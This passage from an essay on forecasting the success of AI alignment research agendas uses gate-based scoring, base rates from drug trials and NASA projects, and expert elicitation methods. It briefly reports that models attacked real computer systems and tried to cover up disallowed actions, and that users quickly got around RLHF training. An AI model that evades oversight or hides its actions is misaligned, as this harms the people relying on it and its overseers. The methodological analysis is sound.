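One objection is that a simple model with a constant chance of success per trial absurdly makes AGI more likely in 1957 than in 1970. Davidson agreed that this was unrealistic and tested versions in which researchers need several breakthroughs. In those versions, the yearly chance starts near zero and rises, and after a few decades it is within a factor of two of the simple model's, if both give the same chance of success over the first hundred years.

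That reply works only for someone who doesn't know how many breakthroughs remain. Davidson calculated that if three independent ones remain, Laplace's 20% becomes 0.8%. A forecaster with a list of gates knows which ones remain, so the simple model is a poor substitute for separate estimates in a pipeline. His calculation also treats the breakthroughs as unrelated, so even if researchers had already made 997 of a thousand, it would not assign a higher probability to the last three.

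An academic reviewer of the report disliked summing up so much ignorance in a single probability, which hides differences like the one between the two funders who both said 50%. Davidson answered that a single figure is enough for someone who maximises expected value, but accepted that more cautious decision rules would need more.

Another reviewer thought that such a simple curve would be least reliable for early dates, which were the report's main product. Davidson thought that a different family of curves with similar inputs would change the estimate by less than a factor of two, because the estimate depends mostly on the inputs. That seems right, but the difficulty is then in choosing the first-trial probability, on which he admitted that reasonable people could differ by a factor of three or more.

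I think the most serious weakness is one that Davidson listed himself: the model leaves out evidence about how close researchers are.

Davidson calculated that if AGI had not arrived by 2025, his 8% for 2036 should fall to 4.6%. It hadn't, but AI improved so much in the five years to 2025 that almost anyone following the field would have raised the estimate. A commenter in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* recalled that Open Philanthropy's other reports gave considerably earlier dates. Davidson offered his figure as a starting point to update on other evidence, and a funder should use such a prior for an agenda in the same way. Gates help because each one gives her a result to update on long before the agenda succeeds or fails.

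### Scoring alignment's own past

Someone could replace some of the imagined cases with real ones by scoring past agendas against the four gates. The thresholds for the lie detector won't fit other methods, but the general tests will: a demonstration on a small scale, success near the frontier, survival of serious attacks, and adoption. The following four cases are a sketch of such a record, not a representative sample.

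Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's choices between its outputs. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues used it to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which passes Gate 1. OpenAI applied it to GPT-3 and made the InstructGPT models the default for its paying developers in January 2022, which passes Gate 2. It then used RLHF for ChatGPT, released that November, but users found ways around the model's training within days, which fails Gate 3. Developers adopted the method anyway, the same kind of shortcut that the lie detector's funder had to allow for.

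Anthropic's interpretability team wanted to explain networks completely. In October 2023 it split the activity of 512 neurons in a tiny language model into more than 4,000 features that people could mostly understand. A generous judge would count that as passing Gate 1. In March 2025 the team reported that its method for tracing computations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts the team tried.

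The turn to nearer-term safety work followed in December 2026. Lindsey explains it partly by saying that models had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions, and Anthropic needed people who could work out why. That would be a good reason to change jobs even if the older goal were within reach. But Lindsey also reports that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, so "Abandoned at Gate 2" seems the fairest verdict.

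Redwood Research, a non-profit laboratory, tried to train a story-writing system never to describe anyone getting hurt. In 2022 Redwood reported that it had fallen well short of this goal, so the project fails Gate 1. Researchers working on Wentworth's natural abstractions agenda are still looking for the next advance in the theory, so the agenda has no result at Gate 1 yet.

| Agenda | Gate 1 | Gate 2 | Gate 3 | Gate 4 |
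|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Passed, 2017 | Passed, 2022 | Failed, 2022 | Adopted without passing Gate 3 |
| Complete explanation of networks | Passed, 2023 | Abandoned, 2026 | – | – |
| Stories without injuries | Failed, 2022 | – | – | – |
| Natural abstractions | Unfinished | – | – | – |
| Passes among finished cases | 2 of 3 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 1 | No cases |
| Mean from the uniform prior | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
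| Mean from the Jeffreys prior | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

These rates are already conditional on passing the earlier gates, and they multiply to 5.0% with the uniform prior and 3.9% with the Jeffreys prior. Their closeness to the lie detector's invented 3.6% is a coincidence. The uniform calculation uses six real outcomes and eight imaginary ones, and at Gate 4 it uses only imaginary ones.

Smith reported that Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a similar turn a year before Anthropic's. The two teams shared many ideas and methods, so the DeepMind case is partly the same evidence. The beta distribution accepts fractions, so the case can be entered as half a failure, which lowers the Gate 2 estimate from 0.50 to 0.44. A full failure would lower it to 0.40.

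### Why the count is probably too favourable

RLHF is on the list because it is famous, and famous successes are easy to find. Many failed projects leave behind only an unfinished draft or nothing at all, and Redwood's frank report is unusual. If 30 of 100 agendas pass a gate, and a historian finds all of those but only half of the 70 failures, the pass rate will appear to be 46% instead of 30%. Davidson's list of 11 ambitious technologies had the same flaw, since people had built all of them, and he made his more conservative estimate to allow for it. The remedy is to draw up the list from a record written before the outcomes were known, such as a funder's grants for one year, and then trace every entry.

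Unfinished cases can bias the count in either direction. If successful teams publish after two years while struggling ones carry on for five, a count made after three years will contain only successes. An early count will understate the success rate if bad ideas fail quickly and good ones take a decade. A count based only on Anthropic's archive of safety goals, for example, would miss the goals that are still open, because the company archives a goal after completing or substantially changing it.

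Davidson's way of counting offers a partial solution, which is to treat each year an agenda spends at a gate as a trial. Suppose that several agendas have spent nine years at a gate between them, and that one has passed. That makes one success and eight failures. Starting from Beta(1, 4), a 20% chance in the first year, the funder arrives at Beta(2, 12), or 14% per year. The chance that a new agenda passes within two years is

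1 − (12/14 × 13/15) ≈ 0.26

The estimate includes the years that ongoing agendas have waited so far. It can also include the years that abandoned agendas waited, but it will then usually be too high, because struggling teams are the most likely to give up.

People also redefine goals after the fact, and the scorer may not notice. A team that has built something useful tends to say it was the goal all along, which turns failures into passes. Critics sometimes do the reverse. Once RLHF was standard in chatbots, some described it as ordinary product development that had never addressed the real alignment problem, which would remove a success from the record.

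A more lenient judge might pass RLHF at both Gate 3 and Gate 4, asking only whether it made models that behave acceptably for ordinary users. With the uniform prior, this raises the estimate for a whole agenda from 5% to 13%.

The best protection is to score each case against the earliest dated statement of its goal. Anthropic's archive makes this possible by showing the February 2026 wording beside the October result. Most older agendas have no stated test, so two people should score each one without seeing each other's verdicts and count a disputed case as part pass and part failure.

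## Borrowing success rates from other fields

Four scored agendas are too few to estimate a probability reliably, but other fields have records of thousands of projects. Using such records to predict a new case is called reference class forecasting. The reference class is the set of past cases that the forecaster chooses as comparable.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman told a story that shows why people need to check how similar projects have done. In the 1970s he was on a team writing a school textbook on decision-making. Its members guessed that they would need about two more years, but the book took eight. One member, an expert on school curricula, gave much the same estimate as everyone else. When Kahneman asked him a few minutes later how similar teams had done, he recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the others had taken at least seven years.

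In this method, the forecaster chooses one or more reference classes, finds the success rate in each, weights the classes by how well they match the new case, and adjusts the result for known differences. An alignment agenda needs the weights because it has several candidate classes and none is obvious, whereas Kahneman's colleague had one obvious class.

### Drug trials

Medicine has the best data on success rates. Phase 1 trials mainly test a drug's safety, Phase 2 trials test whether it works against a given disease, and Phase 3 trials test it on more people and against other treatments. *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters* (Wong, Siah and Lo, 2018) traced more than 21,000 compounds between 2000 and 2015 and found that 13.8% of the industry's programmes (one drug aimed at one disease) ended in approval.

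The figure depends heavily on the counting rule, because trial records have gaps. If a drug appeared in Phase 1 and Phase 3 but not in Phase 2, Wong and colleagues assumed that it had passed Phase 2. Earlier researchers had counted only the transitions they could see and multiplied the rates, and that rule gives 6.9% on the same data. Counting only each drug's main disease gives 21.6%. (In a *Corrigendum* (2018), the three also replaced some of their rates for single phases, which a formatting problem in Excel had corrupted.)

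A newer count, Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?*, covers 2014 to 2023. It gives pass rates of 47%, 28% and 55% for the three phases and 92% for the regulator's decision, which multiply to 6.7%. The Phase 1 rate has fallen from over 75% in 2006–08 to below 40%. Norstella attributes this partly to companies looking for early biological signs that a drug works and dropping weak drugs sooner, so a lower pass rate in a cheap early phase can reflect better screening.

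The rates have changed little over a longer period. In *Need for NAMs*, Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues (2026) collected 60 failure rates from 25 publications. The average success rate was about 10% in the 1960s, 20% in the 1980s and 9% in the 2010s. Some of these researchers belong to groups that promote alternatives to animal testing, so they have a reason to stress failure, but their recent figures are close to the industry's own. They found that nearly a quarter of failures had commercial, strategic or undisclosed reasons, which makes them similar to alignment agendas that are dropped before being tested.

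In both drug development and alignment research, people test an idea on a simple system and then on a complicated one they only partly understand. But a drug enters Phase 1 after years of laboratory and animal work, while many alignment agendas start with little more than an argument. A drug also rarely faces an opponent, apart from microbes and tumours that evolve resistance, whereas an alignment method may have to work on a system that is trying to get round it.

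### Laboratory findings that promised a treatment

A reference class that starts at an earlier stage may suit a young agenda better. *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications* (Contopoulos-Ioannidis et al., 2003) covers 101 articles from leading basic science journals of 1979 to 1983 that clearly promised a new treatment or means of prevention. By October 2002, 27 of the findings had led to a published randomised trial, and 19 to at least one trial with a positive result. Five were licensed for clinical use, and only one of those was widely used.

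The success rate is 5% if success means a licence and 1% if it means wide use. The list also has little bias towards famous successes, because the researchers drew it from articles published before anyone knew how the findings would turn out. Alignment agendas, too, often begin with a publication that promises an application.

A finding that had not led to a published human study within 10 to 12 years was unlikely to lead to one later. For findings that succeeded, the median time from discovery to the first highly cited human study was 24 years, according to *Identifying translational science within the triangle of biomedicine*. Clinical testing went about eight times as fast when one of the authors worked in industry, though companies may have picked the better findings. An alignment funder might expect a similar advantage for agendas with a team member at a frontier developer, who can test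 a method on the newest models.

A treatment can move on to the next stage without having passed a test. *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings* describes a study of 1,026 stroke treatments that researchers had tried on animals. The treatments that went on to human trials had reduced brain damage in animals by about as much as those that did not. If developers choose alignment methods in the same way, the share of methods they try on a frontier model will depend more on the developers' habits than on how well the methods work.

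In *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, Entwistle, Cowey and colleagues (2026) show how much the success rate depends on the definition of success. They reviewed 1,257 studies of treatments for acute injuries in small animals, 20% of which led to human trials. They then classified the outcomes of 83 drugs from that 20%. Three drugs (3.6%) won approval as the first of their kind for the injury in question. Counting four approvals with caveats, such as a drug that followed others of its class, raises the rate to 8.4%. Also counting drugs approved for some other condition raises it to 43%.

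An interpretability tool that failed to detect deception but helped engineers fix ordinary bugs would count as a success only under the loosest of these definitions. Among the drugs, six of the seven approved for the tested injury later showed major safety problems.

### Technology readiness levels

NASA rates technologies on a nine-level scale, from observed basic principles (level 1) to a system that has flown a successful mission (level 9). The levels look a lot like the lie detector's gates, since they include a proof of concept and tests in the laboratory and in a realistic environment. But the available records contain little about failure.

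El-Khoury and Kenley (2014), in *An Assumptions-Based Framework for TRL-Based Cost and Schedule Models*, analysed 19 NASA technologies, all of which had reached technology readiness level (TRL) 6 or 9. This sample can be used to estimate how long success takes, but not how often technologies succeed. Their other dataset, covering 582 Army technologies, contained planned dates instead of actual ones.

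The NASA durations are still a useful warning that a funder who plans with averages would have no allowance for unusually long delays. The standard deviation of the time remaining to level 9 was more than ten years for technologies at the early levels, and fell to 5.6 years for those that had reached level 6. The tiltrotor, an aircraft whose rotors swivel, probably accounts for much of that fall, because it took 22 years to get from level 5 to level 6.

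Deciding when a project has ended is also hard. Pham, Ganel and colleagues (2021), in *A Decade of NASA Strategic Astrophysics Technology Investments*, merged follow-on grants with the original ones, which turned 120 grants and other investigations into 70 projects lasting 4.0 years on average and up to 11. Treating the end of each grant as the end of a project would have counted many continuing efforts as failures. agent-techport's *SBIR/STTR TRL Pipeline* (2026), an unofficial tally of NASA's records, can be misread in a similar way. Of about 3,248 small-business projects that finished between technology readiness levels 5 and 8, only 16% reached level 7 or higher. But the contracts aimed for level 6, so most of the other 84% may have met their goal.

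NASA's technology readiness scale suits alignment engineering, such as turning a working detector into a product, better than research into whether detection is possible. NASA's engineers usually know what their device must do and which physical laws it will obey.

### Long-open mathematical problems

Mathematical conjectures are a more natural reference class for an agenda whose first stage is to develop a theory, such as the search for natural abstractions. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, collected notable conjectures and found that the time they took to be proved fitted a half-life of about 117 years. This implies a 0.6% chance of a proof per year, or about 6% per decade, however long the conjecture has been open.

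In both mathematics and alignment theory, few people are qualified to do the work, and progress may be hard to see until someone has the right idea. But a conjecture is an exact statement that a proof can settle, while alignment theorists still disagree about what to prove and can change the question if it turns out to be too hard. The 0.6% figure is also probably too low for ordinary problems, since conjectures become notable partly through failed attempts to prove them.

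### Comparing projects by effort

One can also ask how much work projects take, rather than how often they succeed. Chris Olah, of Anthropic, drew a scale of how hard alignment might be, running from trivial through steam engines, the Apollo programme and the P versus NP problem to impossible. (P versus NP is the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.) In July 2026, a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, put numbers on the scale.

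| Project | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Steam engine safety, about 1700–1900 | 15,000–30,000 |
| Rocketry up to the end of Apollo, 1903–1972 | 3.3–3.7 million |
| P versus NP, since 1971 | 3,000–6,000 so far |
| AI safety and alignment, since 2001 | 3,600–27,000 so far |

The writer then looked at how far the finished projects had got after as much work as alignment has had. Steam engine safety reached 3,600 person-years in about 1870, when engineers had safety valves and understood much of thermodynamics, and 27,000 around 1900, when the work was nearly done. Rocketry reached the same totals in 1945 and 1954. By 1954, American rockets could fly 200 miles before crashing, and most informed people thought a Moon landing was decades or generations away. The writer thought alignment seemed less advanced than steam engine safety had been after that much work, but somewhat more advanced than rocketry,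 and guessed that it is 10–20% done.

If that guess is right, the whole job will take between 18,000 person-years (3,600 divided by 20%) and 270,000 (27,000 divided by 10%). Even this wide range is weakly supported, because the effort estimates came from language models. Given similar material, Anthropic's Claude estimated in one attempt that alignment work so far had taken 5,300–8,700 person-years, while OpenAI's ChatGPT estimated 12,000–26,000. The writer found no clear reason for the difference and used the lowest and highest figures from all the attempts.

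The comparison also can't provide a success rate. Steam engines became safe and Apollo reached the Moon, so comparing alignment only with these two assumes that it will eventually be finished. Controlled fusion would fit the list just as well, and an enormous amount of work since the 1950s has not produced a commercial power station. The guess is also about the whole field, whereas the lie detector's four stages would take 30 person-years, a tiny part of the work the field has already done. The field's progress is weak evidence about whether this detector will survive three months of attacks.

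### The reference class problem

The logician John Venn pointed out in 1866 that any single thing has countless properties and therefore belongs to countless classes, each with its own frequency. The reference class problem is the question of which frequency to use. In the 1940s, Hans Reichenbach proposed using the narrowest class with reliable statistics.

His rule often fails to pick out one class. Wong and colleagues found success rates of 3.4% for cancer drugs and 33.4% for vaccines against infectious diseases. A cancer vaccine has something in common with both, and until someone has counted enough cancer vaccines to estimate their own success rate, the two best-documented classes give rates that differ tenfold.

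The lie detector is harder to place, since it belongs to none of the counted classes and slightly resembles all of them.

| If the lie detector is like | and success is | the rate is |
|---|---|---|
| a drug entering trials, 2000–2015 | approval for one disease | 13.8% |
| a drug entering trials, 2014–2023 | approval | 6.7% |
| a promising laboratory finding | a licence | 5% |
| a promising laboratory finding | wide use | 1% |
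| an injury drug that has reached human trials | first-of-its-kind approval for that injury | 3.6% |
| an injury drug that has reached human trials | approval for any condition | 43% |

A supporter of the agenda could cite the 43% and a critic the 1%, and both figures would come from real counts. A funder can make such selective citation harder by having one person choose and weight the classes before a colleague looks up the rates, and by using the same classes for every agenda of the same kind.

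### Mixing two classes

Suppose the lie detector has passed Gate 1, and its funder wants a starting value for Gate 2, the test on a model near the frontier. Phase 2 trials are similar because they are the first proper test of whether a treatment works in the patients it is for, and 28% of drugs pass. Of the 27 laboratory findings that reached a randomised trial, 19 (70%) had at least one positive result, which is an easier test to pass because a finding could have several trials.

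Gate 2 has fixed thresholds, like a Phase 2 trial, but the team can retrain the detector and try again within the two years. The funder therefore gives Phase 2 a weight of 0.7 and the laboratory findings 0.3. (The weights, like the two adjustments below, are invented.) Her average is

m = 0.7 × 0.28 + 0.3 × 0.70 ≈ 0.41

and the disagreement between the classes gives a variance of

0.7 × 0.3 × (0.70 − 0.28)² ≈ 0.037

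This would be enough if the true rate for detectors had to be either 28% or 70%. It could easily be something else, so she allows for an error of about 0.15 in carrying either rate over to AI. Squaring this gives 0.0225, which brings the total variance v to about 0.06. The beta distribution with this mean and variance has

a + b = m(1 − m)/v − 1 ≈ 3

The last step is to adjust for known differences. Frontier models will change while the team is working, and the funder thinks this cuts the odds of passing by a third, from 0.69 to 0.46. That lowers the probability from 41% to about 31%. Keeping a + b at 3, she ends up close to Beta(1, 2), which has a mean of 33% and gives a 90% chance that the true rate lies between 3% and 78%.

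The thousands of drug trials thus carry only as much weight as three imagined agendas, one of which passed. That seems about right, because a drug and a lie detector have so little in common. Three real cases would count as much as all the drug trials. Adding two real cases, RLHF's pass at Gate 2 and the abandonment of Anthropic's older interpretability goal, gives Beta(2, 3), with a mean of 40%.

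The allowance for carrying rates over is essential. Suppose the funder had estimated the whole agenda's chance of success from the 5% for laboratory findings and the 6.7% for recent drugs, weighting them equally and making no allowance. Because the two rates are so close, the formula would give an a + b of about 760, as if she had watched 760 alignment agendas run to completion. But both rates come from medicine, so their agreement is no evidence that either applies to AI.

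### Benchmarks adjusted by data and expert opinion

Drug companies face a milder version of the same problem, because each new drug differs from the average one. *Improving the assessment of the probability of success* (Hampson, Bornkamp and colleagues, 2021) describes a method from Novartis that starts with a base rate and then adds information about the particular drug.

A statistical model fitted to a database of 7,956 drug programmes predicts the pass rate at each phase from features such as the disease area and the type of molecule, instead of relying on a single reference class. For one heart drug about to enter Phase 3, the model gave a 70% chance of passing Phase 3 and an 88% chance of approval after that, or 62% for both.

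To use the drug's own trial data, they needed a prior for how well it worked. Their prior combined two possibilities, that the drug has no useful effect or that its effect is close to the company's target. They set the weights so that a standard programme would succeed as often as the industry's records suggest, which for this drug meant 23% on no useful effect and 77% on an effect near the target. The funder who thought an approach was either sound or misconceived had the same kind of belief, and he could use this method to set his weights from a base rate instead of by feel.

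The drug's earlier trial had measured a biomarker, a chemical sign of the disease, while Phase 3 would measure illness and deaths. No data linked the two well enough, so four experts estimated the relationship. For each of three possible effects on the biomarker, they spread 25 chips, each worth 4% of probability, over the possible effects on patients. An alignment panel could do the same for proxy measures, for example by judging what share of real lies a detector would catch if it caught 95% of planted ones.

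Hampson and colleagues then simulated the Phase 3 trial many times.

| The drug | Probability |
|---|---|
| has a statistically significant effect on illness | 57% |
| and also meets the company's target for illness, with a favourable trend in deaths | 50% |
| and also shows no serious safety problem | 48% |
| and also wins approval and meets all the remaining targets | 38% |

The step from 48% to 38% used a survey in which thirty experienced Novartis staff had estimated how many of 100 imaginary programmes with a given set of risks would fail after a good Phase 3 result. They knew that about 90% of applications succeed overall. For a programme with this drug's risks (medium in one category and low in four), their answers imply a success rate of about 83%. Going from 90% to 83% lowers the odds of success from 9 to about 4.9, a factor of 0.55. Applying this factor to the drug's own 88% gives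 80%, and 80% of 48% is 38%.

This last technique transfers easily to alignment, because experts only have to judge how much a feature matters. Suppose a funder tells a panel that 30% of detectors survive Gate 3, and the panel estimates 20% for detectors trained only on planted lies. That estimate multiplies the odds by 0.58. If the funder later decides that 40% is a better base rate, she can apply the same factor to get 28% without asking the panel again.

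The evidence that the whole method improves accuracy is weak. The researchers' trials convinced them that it does, but a retrospective assessment of a single drug can't show this. They also concede that industry benchmarks may be irrelevant for highly novel treatments, such as new gene therapies, and suggest asking experts directly about the size of the effect for these. Most alignment agendas probably resemble a new gene therapy more than another heart drug.

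### Rating features instead of predicting outcomes

Sievert and colleagues (2024) used base rates from existing technologies to project the cost of machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, which have almost no history of their own. Analysts project an established technology's cost from its experience rate, the percentage by which cost falls each time total installed capacity doubles. Sievert's team asked experts to rate the complexity of each component's design and how much it had to be customised for each site. They then gave the component a range of experience rates from existing technologies with similar ratings.

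Experts can judge how complicated a machine is much better than they can guess its price in 2050. Complexity plausibly affects that price, because people learn faster from making thousands of identical solar panels than from building a few nuclear plants to different designs.

Mueller, Steffen and Schmidt (2026) applied the same framework to geothermal power in *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*. Across 206 conventional plants with known costs, the cost rose by about 20% with each doubling of capacity. Two new kinds of plant, which can work in many more places, have no cost record. Based on experts' ratings, Mueller and colleagues concluded that costs might fall within some countries but were unlikely to fall quickly worldwide. The International Energy Agency had asked experts about future costs directly, and its projections include falls of up to 80% by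 2035. It's too early to know which approach did better, but the gap between their results shows how much the form of the question can matter.

For alignment agendas, experts could rate how quickly a failure would become visible, how much of a method must be rebuilt for each new model, and whether anyone can test it before very capable systems exist. But four scored agendas are too few to estimate how these features affect pass rates. Someone would have to rate several hundred finished projects from other fields, fit the relationship there, and assume it holds for AI. That would be a stronger assumption than the one about cost, where the same two features had already separated technologies with fast learning from those with slow learning.

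### When AI does the research

Nearly all these rates come from research by people, but AI now does a growing share of the work. The July 2026 post mentioned a problem about two mathematical functions, the permanent and the determinant, as a possible approach to P versus NP. The problem centred on VP ≠ VNP, a then open conjecture from the 1970s, which implies that the permanent can't be computed with a reasonable number of additions and multiplications. Four months later, on 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released computer-checkable, AI-written proofs of the conjecture, as Scott Aaronson described in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

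If conjectures have a half-life of 117 years, the chance of a proof in those four months was 0.2%. That proof alone would be weak evidence against the historical rate, because the problem was picked after it was solved. But AI solved other famous problems in the same year, so the historical rate for conjectures is clearly out of date.

It's less clear how AI will change the rates for other gates. A computer can check a proof quickly, so faster thinking leads almost directly to faster results. A detector needs experiments on frontier models, attacks by outside teams and a decision by a developer. AI can speed up the experiments, but it will also make the attackers better, which could lower the pass rate at Gate 3.

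The history of drug development suggests that better tools don't necessarily raise success rates. Drug developers gained gene sequencing and far more computing power between the 1960s and the 2010s, yet about one drug in ten succeeded at both the start and the end of that period. Norstella attributes the recent decline in success rates partly to companies moving on to diseases that are harder to treat. Alignment researchers may face the same problem, because the models they have to make safe improve along with their tools.

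Faster research raises the chance of passing a gate by its deadline, even if the share of agendas that eventually succeed stays the same. At the old rate for conjectures, a three-year theory stage would succeed 1.8% of the time. If AI made the work ten times as fast, three years would be equivalent to thirty, and the chance would rise to 16%. Faster research also changes effort comparisons. The Alignment Forum writer thought that AI systems, if people could trust them enough, might do millions of person-years of alignment work in a few years, while people planned, supervised and checked it. Progress on an Apollo-sized problem would then be limited mainly by how fast people can check the work.

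A funder can allow for all this by giving less weight to rates from the human era. If she halves her Beta(1, 2) prior for Gate 2 to Beta(0.5, 1), the mean stays at 33%, but two passes by recent agendas would raise it to 71% instead of 60%.

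## Eliciting and combining expert judgements

To turn drug trials into a prior for Gate 2, the lie detector's funder had to invent two weights, an allowance for error and an adjustment to the odds. People who study lie detectors could probably have chosen better numbers. Structured elicitation is a fixed procedure for getting probabilities from experts and combining them.

Experts' answers depend on the wording of the question and whose opinion they hear first, so the procedure matters, but there is little evidence about which procedure is best. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* (Bojke, Soares and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 16 sets of guidelines. The guidelines agreed on only a few points, such as using a panel of five to ten experts, doing a trial run and giving written reasons for each judgement. For almost all the other choices, the review found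 hardly any experimental support.

### Setting up a panel for Gate 3

Suppose the funder wants a panel to estimate the chance that the detector will survive the attacks at Gate 3. (The panel and its answers are invented.) She follows IDEA, short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA* (Jiang, Baribeau and colleagues, 2026) explains how to use it for trials in rare diseases, where records are also scarce. It allows two weeks to four months for preparation and two to six weeks for the elicitation.

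Jiang and colleagues recommend 10 to 20 experts, but the funder finds only five who know the subject and have the time. She looks for variety more than seniority, because publication records and years of experience predict accuracy poorly. Her panel consists of a specialist in breaking models' safeguards, a researcher on a rival agenda, an outside evaluator, an interpretability researcher and a member of the detector's own team. None of them will later judge whether the detector passed. She also records why others declined. If several refused because they thought the method was hopeless, the panel is probably too optimistic.

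Everyone receives the same evidence file, which contains the exact wording of the gate, the results from Gates 1 and 2, the results of attacks on earlier detectors, and base rates from other fields. It should give several base rates, since people tend to start from a number they have seen and adjust too little. Brown (2019), in *Eliciting Expert Opinion in Acquisition Cost and Schedule Estimating*, describes this bias, called anchoring, and notes that experts also often make assumptions without stating them. For instance, they may assume that a design will not change, even when they would call a change very likely if asked. A panelist might similarly assume that the detector will face the same model at Gate 3 as at Gate 2.

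Before asking the real questions, the facilitator explains what a 90% range is and has everyone practise on an unrelated quantity, such as tomorrow's temperature at noon. Brown reviewed experiments on business and engineering problems and found that training, feedback and a structured procedure all reduced overconfidence, though none removed it.

### Asking for a range and fitting a beta distribution

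The main question is: "Imagine 100 detectors that use this method and have passed Gates 1 and 2. How many would pass Gate 3 within 12 months, with eight person-years of work?" Each panelist gives the lowest and highest plausible numbers, then a best estimate. They then say how confident they are, from 50% to 100%, that the true number lies between the lowest and highest. Hemming, Armstrong and colleagues report in *Improving expert forecasts in reliability* that asking for the confidence afterwards leads to less overconfidence than asking directly for a 90% range.

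Jiang and colleagues borrow this format from clinical practice and ask doctors how many of 20 patients would have a given outcome. Doctors can think of real patients when they answer. The wording makes the question about lie detectors easier to understand, but the panelists have no such experience to draw on, because nobody has seen 100 lie detectors under attack.

Suppose the evaluator answers 10, 60 and 30, with 80% confidence. The analyst first stretches the range to 90% confidence by multiplying each side by 90/80:

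30 − 20 × 90/80 = 7.5  and  30 + 30 × 90/80 ≈ 64

The analyst then looks for the beta distribution whose 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles come closest to 7.5%, 30% and 64%. Beta(2, 4) fits well, with percentiles of 7.6%, 31% and 66%. (The stretching is crude. At 50% confidence, the lower end would have been below zero, and the analyst would have had to move it.)

Beta(2, 4) carries as much weight as six imagined agendas, two of which passed. Jiang and colleagues advise showing experts this equivalent number of cases so that they can revise answers that overstate their knowledge. The evaluator might well agree that his knowledge of detectors is worth about six cases. An expert who gave a range of 28 to 32 percent would see that she had claimed as much knowledge as she would have from watching more than a thousand cases.

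The format works badly for an expert who thinks the pass rate is either 90% or 10%, as one of the two funders who said 50% did. He would answer 10, 90 and 50, and the best-fitting distribution is roughly Beta(1.5, 1.5), which peaks at 50%, a rate he considers impossible. After one pass, that distribution gives a 63% chance of passing the next time, but his beliefs imply 82%. The facilitator should ask him for the two rates and the chance of each, and the form should have a space for them.

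### Discussion and revised estimates

The panelists first answer alone. The analyst then plots everyone's ranges without names, so that nobody defers to the most senior person. The facilitator asks the panelists why their ranges differ.

Experts often understand the question differently. Suppose the interpretability researcher first answered 85%, assuming that the attackers would see only the detector's verdicts, but the funder had promised them full access to the detector. Once the facilitator points this out, the researcher lowers his answer to 60%. After the discussion, everyone answers again in private, and these second answers are the ones used.

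Hemming and colleagues tested these steps for the Australian Department of Defence, which wanted to predict losses of an aircraft that its forces had never flown. The experts answered 17 questions about the aircraft and others with known answers. Eleven of the 20 experts had looked up or already knew some of those answers, so the researchers scored only the other nine. On 14 usable questions, the average expert's 90% ranges contained the truth 36% of the time. An equally weighted combination of all nine experts' ranges contained it 93% of the time, but was about twice as wide. After the discussion, eight of the nine had better-calibrated ranges and seven had more accurate best estimates, though six were still badly overconfident.

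The sample was only nine people, but their overconfidence was severe enough to matter to anyone who plans to ask a single expert. Combining their answers corrected far more of the overconfidence than the discussion did.

The last step is to write down the reasons for each estimate. If the safeguards specialist gave a low estimate because attackers broke every earlier detector within a week, the funder will know to revisit that estimate when a new detector survives for a month.

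### Combining five split answers

After the discussion, the panel is still deeply divided.

| Expert | Fitted distribution | Mean | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, specialist in breaking safeguards | Beta(1, 99) | 1% | 0.05–3% |
| B, researcher on a rival agenda | Beta(1, 9) | 10% | 0.6–28% |
| C, outside evaluator | Beta(2, 4) | 33% | 8–66% |
| D, interpretability researcher | Beta(6, 4) | 60% | 34–83% |
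| E, member of the detector's team | Beta(7, 3) | 70% | 45–90% |

The simplest combination is the average of the five means, 35%. A common alternative is to average the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and convert the result back to a probability:

(−4.60 − 2.20 − 0.69 + 0.41 + 0.85)/5 ≈ −1.25, which corresponds to 22%

The two rules differ most in how they treat extreme answers. If A had said 0.1% instead of 1%, the average of the probabilities would have stayed at 35%, while the log-odds average would have fallen to 15%. That drop is reasonable if A has strong evidence for 0.1% that the others lack. But few people can tell a 1% chance from a 0.1% chance on a question like this, and the log-odds rule gives a lot of influence to whoever is most willing to give a tiny probability.

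Averaging log-odds is equivalent to taking the geometric means of the pass probabilities and of the failure probabilities, then rescaling the two means to add up to one. The rescaling is essential. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, point out that if two experts give probabilities of 0.01 and 0.99, the geometric mean is about 0.10, although the experts are exactly opposed. The experts' failure probabilities also have a geometric mean of about 0.10, so rescaling gives 50%.

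The choice between the rules depends on why the experts disagree. If one camp is right about the method and the other is wrong, and the funder can't tell which, her probability of a pass should be the plain average of the experts' probabilities. If each expert holds different evidence, both rules can give an answer too close to 50%. If two experts start at even odds and each finds independent evidence favoring a pass by four to one, both will say 80%. Neither rule can go above that, but someone with both pieces of evidence should say 94%. This concern is weaker after the panelists have shared an evidence file and held a discussion, because they have then seen mostly the same evidence. For a split like this one, the plain average seems the better choice.

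The funder also needs to know how uncertain the pass rate is. Averaging the five experts' distributions gives a 90% range of 0.3% to 83%. Averaging the ends of their ranges is simpler, but it gives 18% to 54%, which excludes four of the five experts' means and reflects what the panel knows much less accurately. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, call this simpler method a common and severe mistake, although Jiang and colleagues say that the evidence is mixed and that IDEA's guidance recommends the method.

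Combining experts' whole distributions can also give a better single best guess than averaging their medians. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The answer was 200. The average of their medians was 533, while the median of their combined distribution was close to 200. Across 570 such predictions, Cooke and colleagues found that errors from averaging medians were typically 46% larger than those from combining distributions.

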